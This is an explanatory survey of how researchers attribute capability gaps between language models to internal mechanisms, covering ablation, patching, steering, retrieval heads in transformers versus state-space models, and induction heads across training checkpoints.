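# Explaining capability differences between AI models through their internals

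## What it takes to explain a capability gap from a model's internals

A capability gap is a difference in how well two AI models do a named task. Researchers measure it from the models' outputs, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To explain the gap, they have to find a mechanism, which is a set of parts inside a network and the computation they carry out, and show that it accounts for some or all of the difference. The claim that it does so is called an attribution. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the inside of a neural network produces its behaviour. It is needed because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people design the training procedure but not what the network learns from it.

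Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a gap that scores alone don't explain. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and built a copy of it as a state-space model, a design that compresses all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. They trained each layer of the copy separately to imitate the matching layer of the original. On a group of tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the copy came close, scoring 64% to the original's 69%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, the copy scored 33% and the original 67%, while guessing gives 25%.

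The copy had evidently kept most of the knowledge that many people take MMLU to test. It may have lost the ability to match an answer to its letter, or it may have handled longer prompts badly. Both guesses fit the scores, but neither identifies a part of the network. Choosing between them requires looking inside the two models.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and finally converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The vectors that run through the stack make up the residual stream. A layer adds to the stream and does not overwrite it:

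vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier components added. This makes transformers convenient to study, because a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the computation continue.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each available token, then adds the weighted mixture of their information to the current token's vector. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads working in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately by expanding it, applying a nonlinear function to each entry and compressing the result. Roughly speaking, MLP layers transform the information that attention moves and supply stored facts. Activations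 are the numbers that components produce on a particular input. They change with every prompt, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Single neurons are awkward to use in explanations because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. In practice, this structure is usually a direction in that space.

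A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions in use. Each direction in the dictionary is called a latent. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and judge what those texts have in common. The name is a hypothesis, and only an experiment that changes the latent and observes the model's behaviour can show that the latent matters. Many latents may have no causal role.

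A circuit is a small subgraph of a network's components and their connections that is said to produce a particular behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified a circuit for entity tracking. Their prompts describe seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and end with "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple". In Llama-7B, an older relative of the model above, the circuit consists of 72 attention heads in four groups. These heads pass along the box's position in the list, rather than its label or contents, and the last group uses that position to fetch the object. With all other heads disabled, the model still answered 66% of the prompts correctly, the same share as with every head active. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

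### Ablation, patching and steering

Disabling heads in this way is called ablation. The researcher switches off a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measures what the model loses. In an unusually clean example, Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two. The reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU. Without the head in the next-to-last layer, it scored 24%, no better than guessing, while its score on the knowledge tests stayed at 39%. An ablation of this kind establishes that the model needs the component for the task, but the component may only support other parts of the model that do the task.

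Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run or another model and measures the effect on the output. Researchers usually run a model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as a box prompt with different labels and objects. They then insert one component's clean activation into the corrupted run. If this restores the correct answer, the component carried information that the answer depends on.

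To compare models, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, a variant that keeps the prompt fixed and takes the activation from the other model. When they inserted activations from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B into the same heads of the base model, its entity tracking improved. The technique assumes that the two models encode information in a similar way, which is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned version but much less so for two models trained separately.

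Activation patching can make a head look decisive when it merely collects or amplifies a signal from earlier components, because an activation contains whatever those components have contributed to it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Weight Patching* by copying the weights of a single head or neuron from a specialised model into its base model, keeping the prompt the same, and measuring how much of the specialised model's internal state reappears. This helps to distinguish where training changed the computation from where the change becomes visible.

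Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

Researchers often compute a direction for a behaviour by taking the average activation on examples that show it and subtracting the average on examples that don't. Pushing a model's activations along a direction computed from refused and accepted requests, for example, can strongly change how often the model refuses. This is evidence that the direction has a causal influence on refusal, but the push may affect several features at once, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

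Steering experiments also need a control, because a large enough steering vector in any direction will disrupt a network. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered two base models and closed about 77% of the gap to their reasoning-trained versions on two mathematics benchmarks. When they used random vectors of the same length instead, both models did worse than with no steering.

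### Five pairs of models

Which of these tools a researcher can use depends on the pair. The comparisons come in this order:

1. Two architectures, such as a transformer and a state-space model. Their components do not correspond one to one, unless somebody has built one model to imitate the other layer by layer.
2. Two checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run. The best-known mechanism here is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it then.
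3. A model and its fine-tuned version, which has had further training on narrower data. One instrument for this pair is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that researchers train on the activations of both models at once.
4. A base model and its reasoning-trained version, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
5. A small model and a large one. Their vectors normally differ in length, so an activation from one does not fit into the other.

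Checkpoints, fine-tuned models and reasoning-trained models usually have the same architecture as the models they are compared with, so researchers can swap parts between them directly. When the architecture or size differs, researchers mostly have to rely on separate experiments on each model, which makes it harder to show that an internal difference explains the capability gap.

### How much an attribution claims

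The weakest kind of attribution is a claim that a mechanism differs between the two models. Searching for such differences is called model diffing, and it usually finds some. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight open models by how their certainty and representations change during processing, and finds marked differences between models with similar benchmark scores. With only eight models, however, most of the study's correlations are not statistically significant. Networks also differ in many ways that don't affect a given task. Barez and colleagues imagine a latent for confessing past faults that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This difference would not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, or that the original has no representation that could produce the same behaviour.

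The claim that the mechanism causes the behaviour is stronger, and testing it requires intervening on the model. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it runs on corrupted activations. Small circuits that pass both tests are rare.

But a mechanism can pass both and still explain nothing about the gap, because the weaker model may have it too. For example, Goat-7B, which is Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, gets 82% of entity-tracking prompts about boxes right, against Llama-7B's 66%. When Prakash and colleagues ran only the 72 heads of Llama-7B's circuit inside Goat-7B, they got 73%, so most of Goat-7B's ability runs through a circuit that the weaker model already had. They attribute the gap mainly to an improvement in one step, the handling of position information. A separate search in Goat-7B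 found a larger circuit of 175 heads that contains nearly all of the old one, so the fine-tuning seems to have added parts as well.

The strongest claim is that the mechanism accounts for a stated share of the gap. To test it, researchers alter the weaker model, for instance by giving it the stronger model's version of the mechanism, and run the benchmark again:

share of the gap recovered = (score of the altered weaker model − score of the weaker model) / (score of the stronger model − score of the weaker model)

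Suppose the weaker model scores 40, the stronger model 80 and the altered weaker model 60. The share of the gap closed is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or one half.

The ratio originated outside interpretability. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used it as "performance gap recovered" to measure how much of its ability a strong model retains when trained on labels from a weak one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it as the same fraction. Both papers use the ratio to evaluate a training method, and it involves no mechanism inside the model. Sun and colleagues apply the same formula to a different score, the similarity between an activation and a direction that represents the instruction in the prompt. Recovering half of the difference in that internal score does not necessarily recover half of the difference on a benchmark.

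The ratio is most informative when two gaps are similar in size. Venhoff and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which scores about 61% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with two reasoning models that other developers had trained from it. One learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, and scores 95.8%. The other learned by imitating another model's written reasoning and scores 97.5%. Steering the base model recovered 59.8% of the gap to the first and 14.8% of the gap to the second, so the two gaps seem to have different causes. However, the researchers concede that the low figure may partly reflect the limits of their steering method, which makes a low share weak evidence that a mechanism is absent.

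A high share can also be misleading. Replacing all of the weaker model's weights with the stronger model's gives a share of 1 but explains nothing. The share is informative only when reported with the size of the alteration and the effect of a random alteration of the same size.

The share recovered is also easy to confuse with other percentages. The old circuit reaches 73% inside Goat-7B, which is 89% of Goat-7B's full score but covers only 7 of the 16 points that separate the two models, or about 44%. The 89% is higher because it includes performance that both models had anyway. The 44% is not strictly a share recovered, since it comes from cutting down the stronger model rather than altering the weaker one.

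The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the smallest pair of models that Venhoff and colleagues tested, the base model scored 28.8% on a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning model 38.5% and the steered base model 39.2%, so steering recovered 107% of the gap. Because the gap is under ten points, a one-point measurement error in the steered score changes the ratio by about ten percentage points.

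### Why benchmarks remain necessary

All the scores in the formula come from a benchmark, so flaws in the benchmark affect the attribution. If test questions leaked into the stronger model's training data, part of the gap is due to memorisation, and researchers looking for the mechanism behind a skill will be trying to explain a difference in skill that partly doesn't exist. If both models score near the maximum, the denominator approaches zero and the share becomes unreliable. Benchmarks also take relatively little effort to run. Barez and colleagues recommend using behavioural tests to decide which behaviours to examine more closely, because mechanistic analysis takes a lot of computation and researchers' time.

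The gap to be explained also depends on the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B and its state-space copy differ by 34 points on MMLU and 5 points on the knowledge tests, and a mechanism that explains most of the MMLU gap may contribute nothing to the gap on the knowledge tests.

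## Comparing two architectures: tracing a gap to a few attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B scores 67% on MMLU, while its state-space copy scores 33%. Researchers traced this gap to a skill, traced the skill to particular attention heads, and then put those heads back into the copy. Restoring the best single layer closed only half of the gap.

### What each architecture keeps of the text

An attention head stores two vectors for every earlier token: a key, which the head uses to find the token, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The current token supplies a third vector, the query. The head compares the query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

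weight of token i = softmax(query · key of token i / √d)

output = sum over earlier tokens of (weight × value)

Here d is the dimension of the key vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weights depend on what the tokens contain, so the head can pick out one relevant token at any distance, but the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

A convolution mixes tokens by distance instead:

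output at position t = sum over distances j of (filter at distance j × input at position t − j)

After training, the filter is the same for every text. A gated convolution multiplies the filter's output, entry by entry, by a transformed copy of the input. This makes the computation depend somewhat on content, but the weights still fix the distances over which tokens interact.

A state-space model carries a memory, called the state, from one token to the next:

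state at t = A × state at t−1 + B × input at t

output at t = C × state at t + D × input at t

In recent versions the matrices depend on the current token, so the model can keep some things and let others fade, but the state never grows. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in a model with seven billion parameters stores 512 MiB, while a recurrent layer stores about 1 MiB. Recurrent models therefore need little memory to run on long texts, but their fixed-size state is also a reason to expect trouble when they have to reproduce an exact detail from far back.

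### Finding the skill

In 2023 it was unclear whether the more efficient designs had a particular weakness, since their average scores were close to those of transformers. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data, covering five architectures and sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They compared the models' perplexity, the exponential of average prediction loss. A model with a perplexity of 11 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The best gated convolution's perplexity was 2.1 points higher than attention's at the smallest size, and about a third of a point higher at 360 million parameters.

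Most of this difference came from one skill, associative recall, which means retrieving something from earlier in the text when part of it comes up again. If a text has explained that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model that meets "Hakuna Matata means no" should predict "worries". Arora and colleagues counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same text, and if that pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can simply memorise. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text. Their share of the gap is:

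share = (difference in log-perplexity on recall tokens × number of recall tokens) / (difference in log-perplexity on all tokens × number of all tokens)

Hyena, a gated convolution with 158 million parameters, has a perplexity of 5.00 on recall tokens, against 2.16 for a transformer with 125 million parameters. That is a difference of 0.84 in log perplexity. Multiplying it by 0.064, the recall tokens' share of all tokens, gives their contribution to the overall gap, about 0.054. Over all tokens the perplexities are 11.60 and 11.01, a log difference of 0.052. Recall tokens therefore account for slightly more than the whole gap, because Hyena is a little better than the transformer on the remaining tokens. The published table lists their share of the gap as 100%. The average share was 82% for gated convolutions but only about 40% for convolutions without gating, because those were also much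 worse at predicting ordinary text.

This share locates the errors in the text but involves no change to either model, so it is not a share of the gap recovered in the sense of the previous section. The case for a causal reading comes from the models' design. The distance between the two mentions of a phrase varies from text to text, and a fixed filter handles this inefficiently. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on recall tokens than a transformer with 70 million. Arora and colleagues closed up to 97.4% of the gap by adding sparse attention whose pattern depended on the input.

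The 82% figure was measured on 2023 models. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the measurement on four newer recurrent designs with about 340 million parameters. Only 1.7% of tokens in their sample were recall tokens, partly because they used a different text collection and tokenizer. All four designs were still clearly worse than attention on these tokens, by 0.12 to 0.22 in log-perplexity. But under the 2023 formula, recall tokens account for only about 7% of DeltaNet's overall gap. The formula cannot be applied to Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which has no overall gap to divide because it predicts the other 98% of tokens slightly better than the transformer.

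The size of the deficit also depends on how the models are prompted. Lindqvist and Orvieto edited trivia passages to contain a substitute answer and counted how often each model produced it. When asked the original question, the transformer gave the substitute 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that preceded the answer in the passage, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. The gap grew from 2 points to 13.5 with the same models and passages.

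### Finding the heads

To find the parts responsible in a transformer, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B one by one. Scores on knowledge tests fell steadily, but the MMLU score stayed almost level until they removed one particular layer, when it collapsed. They kept the smallest model that still worked, then removed individual layers and heads from it. Two heads stood out, one in layer 16 and one in layer 17 (counting from zero).

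On a multiple-choice question these heads work in sequence. Suppose the options are "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port", each on its own line:

1. The Gather head, in layer 16, acts at the line break that ends each option. It gives most of its weight to the tokens of that option and copies their information, including the letter, into the vector at the line break. Each option now has a one-vector summary.
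2. The Aggregate head, in layer 17, acts at the end of the prompt, after "Answer:". It compares the four summaries with what the question requires and gives most of its weight to the one for "B. Access Point".
3. The information in that summary enters the residual stream at the last position, and the model outputs "B".

Earlier work had found a similar pair of heads in Chinchilla, a much larger transformer. Bick and colleagues showed that the pair also looks up entries in a list, and that state-space models contain heads with the same two roles. They tested this description with masks that let Gather heads use only the tokens of their own segment and Aggregate heads only the summaries, and MMLU accuracy did not fall. In the state-space models, however, the heads spread their weight over neighbouring tokens, and more heads are needed. With a single Aggregate head, the pruned Llama kept 98%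 of its MMLU score, whereas a pruned Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, needed four to keep 86%.

The two architectures may not be using the same mechanism. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial recall tasks. They found that transformers link each key to its value as they process the text, while most state-space models seem to make that link only at the last position. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the experimental set-up, since their own models are large and trained on natural language. If the mechanisms do differ, a head from one model may not work in the other, even if it replaces a head with the same role.

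### What pruning hides

Removing either head drops the pruned Llama from 66% to about 25% on MMLU, but it hurts the unpruned model far less. Bick and colleagues gave the unpruned model lists of 20 made-up pairs such as "scallops:84" and asked for one of the values. It answered 85.6% correctly with both heads, 76% without the Gather head, and 62% without the Aggregate head.

The tasks differ, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, but pruning is an obvious explanation for the contrast. It had already removed the later layers and neighbouring heads that might have done the same job as the ablated head. Ablating a head in a pruned model therefore shows that the pruned model depends on it, but exaggerates how much the full model does.

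In a wider search, Bick and colleagues disabled each head of the full Llama-3.1-8B model in turn and ranked the 50 whose removal most hurt performance on the lookup task. Neither of the two named heads is on the list, although a fall to 62% would have put the Aggregate head sixth. The two measurements are hard to reconcile. The discrepancy may come from details of the prompt, since the same paper reports that a single space at the end of the question changes which heads appear to matter.

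Disabling the highest-ranked heads together does reproduce the effect in the full model. Disabling ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads lowered its MMLU score from 68% to 62%, and disabling twenty lowered it to 38%. With twenty disabled, its average on the knowledge tests fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the ability is concentrated in about 2% of the heads, but not the stronger claim that it depends on one or two.

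### MMLU as a test of retrieval

Pruning left Llama's MMLU score unchanged but lowered its average on the knowledge tests from 69% to 39%, where guessing would give about a third. Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU is difficult more because it requires retrieval than because it requires knowledge.

That conclusion goes a little too far. A model that picks the right letter for two thirds of the questions must have the relevant knowledge in some form, since it needs a way to tell that option B is correct before finding the letter "B" is any use. The knowledge tests score the probability of a whole written answer, and removing the last 14 layers may damage the model's ability to produce text as well as its knowledge. It is safer to conclude that MMLU requires both knowledge and retrieval of the right letter, and that a failure of retrieval can hide knowledge the model has.

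Comparing two formats of the same test supports this. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has a standard version, which scores full answers, and a chat version, which asks the model to generate an answer. Disabling twenty retrieval heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 84% to 49% on the chat version but only from 55% to 47% on the standard one. Both versions require the same facts, though their different scoring rules may explain part of the contrast.

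### Putting the heads back

Bick and colleagues used the state-space copy to find out what the weaker model lacks, which ablation in the stronger model cannot establish. The copy's layers are interchangeable with the original's, so the researchers replaced one layer of the copy with the corresponding layer from the original, ran MMLU without further training, and restored the copy before replacing the next layer.

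Most replacements did nothing or made the score worse. Layer 17 raised it from 33% to 50%:

share of the gap recovered = (50 − 33) / (67 − 33) = 0.50

Transplanting only one Aggregate head from that layer gave 44%, a share of 11/34, or about a third. Adding a second Aggregate head from the same layer brought the score back to 50%, so the two heads account for everything the layer contributes. The failed replacements are a good control because each made a change of the same size.

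The source of the other half is less certain. The copy's layers were trained on clean Llama inputs, but in the assembled model each one receives the output of other imitations, so small errors can accumulate. Replacing one layer at a time also misses parts that help only in combination. For example, a sharp Gather head may be of little use while the Aggregate head after it is still a poor imitation. Lost knowledge may account for a small part, since the copy was 5 points behind on the knowledge tests.

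Llamba-8B is good evidence that accumulated error matters a great deal. It has the same state-space architecture as the copy, but its developers went on to train the whole model to imitate Llama. It scores 60.7% on MMLU with no attention heads, so joint training removes about four fifths of the gap that the transplant was meant to explain. The transplant shows what was wrong with this particular copy, and most of that was not a fixed limit of state-space models.

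Llamba-8B is still weak at retrieval. On SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, it scores 20%, while Llama-3.1-8B scores 91%. MMLU requires a model to find one of four short options just above the answer, which an imprecise lookup can often do, but extracting an exact string from a long page is much harder.

### Retraining around ten heads

If a few heads account for the gap, a model that keeps those heads and replaces all the others should do nearly as well as a transformer, even after joint training. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tested this on two small transformers. They ranked the heads by how much performance on the lookup task fell without each one, kept the top ten, replaced the rest with state-space components and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. They trained versions with no attention heads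 the same way. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Original model | Test | No heads kept | Ten heads kept | Original | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | SWDE | 27.7% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 39.2% | 42.1% | 46.0% | 43% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | SWDE | 32.1% | 81.0% | 82.5% | 97% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | MMLU | 51.9% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 43% |

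The claim holds up very well on web pages, but on MMLU ten heads again recover less than half of the gap. Some of the shortfall comes from the imitation training. A version of Llama-3.2-1B that kept all 512 heads and went through the same training reached only 45.0%, and measured against that score, ten heads recover half of the gap. The Qwen hybrid reached 57.0% with thirty heads, so some of the remaining gap seems to come from heads that the lookup task ranks lower.

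The paper's headline result is that 2% of heads recover over 95% of performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. This result uses a different measure, the hybrid's average score divided by the original's. The Llama version with no attention heads already reaches 49% on this measure, and a group average doesn't show the difference between SWDE and MMLU.

The choice of heads matters more than their number. A hybrid that kept all 96 heads of layers 1, 6 and 11 scored 51% on SWDE, while the hybrid with ten selected heads scored 71%. However, all the models had fewer than three billion parameters, and a larger transformer may spread retrieval over more heads. Some state-space heads also still contributed to retrieval. In a Llama hybrid with twenty attention heads, five of the 492 state-space heads had a substantial effect on the lookup task.

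### Where hybrids do their retrieval

Many recent models combine both kinds of layer from the start, including very large ones such as Kimi K3. Retrieval can develop in either kind during training, so these models allow a further test. In Zamba2-7B, which has mostly state-space layers, Bick and colleagues disabled the aggregation step in nine attention heads and left every state-space layer intact. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

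Other hybrids show the same division. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from three of them, and retrieval dropped to zero. With 15% of the attention heads in place, retrieval was nearly perfect. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another. The answer's content came from the first text and its language from the second.

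A finer experiment contradicts, for some models, Michalak and Abreu's description of the separation as complete. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used questions that require two lookups, such as where the ball is if it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. They patched activations from one story into another to measure where in the model "Alice" turns into "garden". In the hybrid Nemotron-H, the few attention layers did 95% of this conversion on the main task. Yet in four of seven hybrids, the recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also look things up, though their influence was modest. Writing a different fact into their memory shifted the answer towards that fact, multiplying its odds by 1.3 to 2.7.

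The architecture also doesn't determine which layers will do the retrieving. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained tiny hybrids to copy five digits across a long gap. The recurrent layers learned the task first, which left little error for the attention layers to learn from. When they froze the recurrent layers partway through training, the contribution of attention rose sharply. They then gave the attention layers a head start in language models of up to one billion parameters. At 510 million parameters, the model trained this way relied on three attention heads for long-range retrieval and averaged 34.7% on recall tests, while the model with ordinary training relied on one head and averaged 30.5%. The number of heads a model uses for retrieval therefore depends partly on the order in which its parts learn.

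### Architecture or training?

Bick and colleagues trace the weakness of state-space heads to their fixed-size memory. Newer measurements by Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that memory size is often not what limits them. They found that a recurrent layer can recall about one pair for every 36 numbers in its state. At that rate, a single layer of the size used in their language models should hold about 3,600 pairs. One such layer, trained directly on the task, retrieved 3,442 out of 4,096.

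Ordinary training evidently leaves much of this capacity unused, perhaps because recall helps predict so few tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto kept the architecture and the amount of training data the same, but during the last fifth of training they repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. Together, these changes closed the gap to a normally trained transformer on long-distance recall tokens, though they made general prediction slightly worse.

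This is compatible with attributing the gap to particular heads. A transformer may well do its retrieval in a few heads, and recurrent models may imitate those heads badly because of the training signal. But to show that the architecture causes the gap, researchers would also need evidence that the gap survives a serious attempt to train the weaker architecture on the missing skill.

### Matched models in 2026

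The comparisons so far involve small models, imitations or models with different training histories. Merrill and colleagues compare a larger, more closely matched pair. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer in which three quarters of the layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid 7B replaces those layers with recurrent ones and uses nearly the same data and training recipe. The hybrid reached the transformer's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9% at 64,000 tokens and the transformer scored 70.9%, with the same method for extending both models to long texts. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer led 95.8% to 92.8%.

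Three quarters of a model's layers can therefore be replaced with recurrent ones without lowering its score on the benchmark that first exposed the gap. This fits the idea that retrieval needs only a small amount of full attention, but it does not show which heads matter, because the hybrid keeps all of the transformer's full-attention layers.

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines which tokens the hybrid predicts better than the transformer. The hybrid's advantage is largest on nouns, verbs and other content words, and it shrinks almost to zero where the text repeats a long sequence of earlier tokens. Li and Merrill also compared three one-billion-parameter models, one of them purely recurrent. The recurrent model and the transformer had about the same average loss late in training. But the recurrent model was worse by 0.10 to 0.20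 in log-perplexity on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, and better on content words without repetition. Two models with the same average loss can therefore have capability gaps in opposite directions, and each gap would need its own attribution.

Reasoning-trained versions of the Olmo pair differ in the same two ways. Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, tested them on artificial problems of increasing length. On a chain of 32 collisions among 32 particles, where each step changes the velocities for the next, the hybrid answered 94% correctly and the transformer 49%. On arithmetic that requires looking up many earlier variables, the transformer led by 56% to 30%. Reasoning training made a larger difference than architecture on most tasks. Without it, for example, both models stayed near chance on the collisions. Some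 of the transformer's errors on long problems were runs that ran out of tokens before giving an answer, so a low score does not always mean that the model computed the wrong result.

Rawat and colleagues measured only the models' outputs. If recurrent layers track changing quantities, the hybrid should lead on the collisions, as it did, but nobody has yet ablated or transplanted the components that would have to do this tracking.

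## Comparing checkpoints of one training run: induction heads and in-context learning

Two checkpoints of one training run share an architecture and a history, so each attention head in the late checkpoint is a later state of the head in the same place in the early one. This lets researchers follow a mechanism as it forms. But training changes every part of the network at once, so many of the differences between the two checkpoints may have appeared at about the same time as a new capability without contributing to it.

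The best-studied example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads produce most of it. Later experiments support this under one definition of in-context learning but are evidence against it under another.

### The induction circuit

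Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. An induction circuit predicts C, using two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every token to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at C now records that B came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the final B. Its query encodes the current token, B. Its keys come from the part of each vector where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at C also encodes B. The two match, and the head gives most of its weight to C.
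3. The head copies the identity of C to the final position, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

The circuit doesn't depend on what A, B and C are, so it works even on random sequences that never occurred in training. It is one way to perform associative recall, a task on which transformers and convolutions differ.

A one-layer transformer cannot do this. All its heads read the starting vectors, and the starting vector at C contains nothing about the token before C. A head at the final B could find the earlier B, but it would then copy B. To find C, it needs a key at C that describes the preceding token, and a head in an earlier layer has to put that information there. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seems to have a variant in which the earlier head finds the previous B and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. This variant also needs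 two heads.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this description on two-layer transformers in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating the head this avoided. The idealised version avoided 99% of the increase for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token avoided about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%, which leaves about a quarter unexplained.

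### Measuring the heads and the capability

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, then compute a prefix-matching score for each head:

prefix-matching score = average attention weight, across the second copy, on the token that followed the current token in the first copy

A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. In eight small open models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines, the best head in each scores between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01. The score measures only where a head attends, but Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to.

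Their measure of the capability is the in-context learning score:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token, averaged over many texts

The loss at a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so it is negative when the model benefits from the extra context. Many later papers reverse the subtraction and call the result the token-loss difference. The gains below follow that convention and are positive. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model's perplexity is about a third lower at the later token.

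This score is a poor measure of overall ability. After early training, it is about the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, which come before the earliest token the score uses. A more familiar meaning of in-context learning is few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model must complete a new one. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss-based measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot learning ability on average.

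### A change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. In the same window, the in-context gain rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the loss fell unusually steeply, producing a bump in the loss curve. The gain then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

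The models' errors also changed in ways the circuit would explain. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at "Mrs Potter" on its first appearance, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in language modelling would not explain the new mistake.

Timing alone is weaker evidence for the large models than for the small ones. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at intervals that doubled. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans one doubling, so two changes in "the same window" may only have happened between the same neighbouring snapshots. Induction heads and the gain in in-context learning may also share a cause. If models learn at this point how to combine heads across layers, other mechanisms that contribute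 to the gain may form alongside induction heads.

### Six lines of evidence

The table shows how Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning, as the score measures it. Attention-only models are transformers without MLP layers.

| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
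| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads lowers the gain | Strong, causal | None |
| Some induction heads do more than copy | None | Plausibility |
| The circuit's workings imply a contribution | Weak, mechanistic | None |
| Small and large models develop alike | None | Analogy |

The ablations are the strongest evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from in-context learning, while removing most other heads increased it. Such a model's output is nearly a sum of its heads' contributions, so removing a head gives a fair measure of what it adds. This measure is less reliable in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can disturb later neurons even if the head had no useful role of its own.

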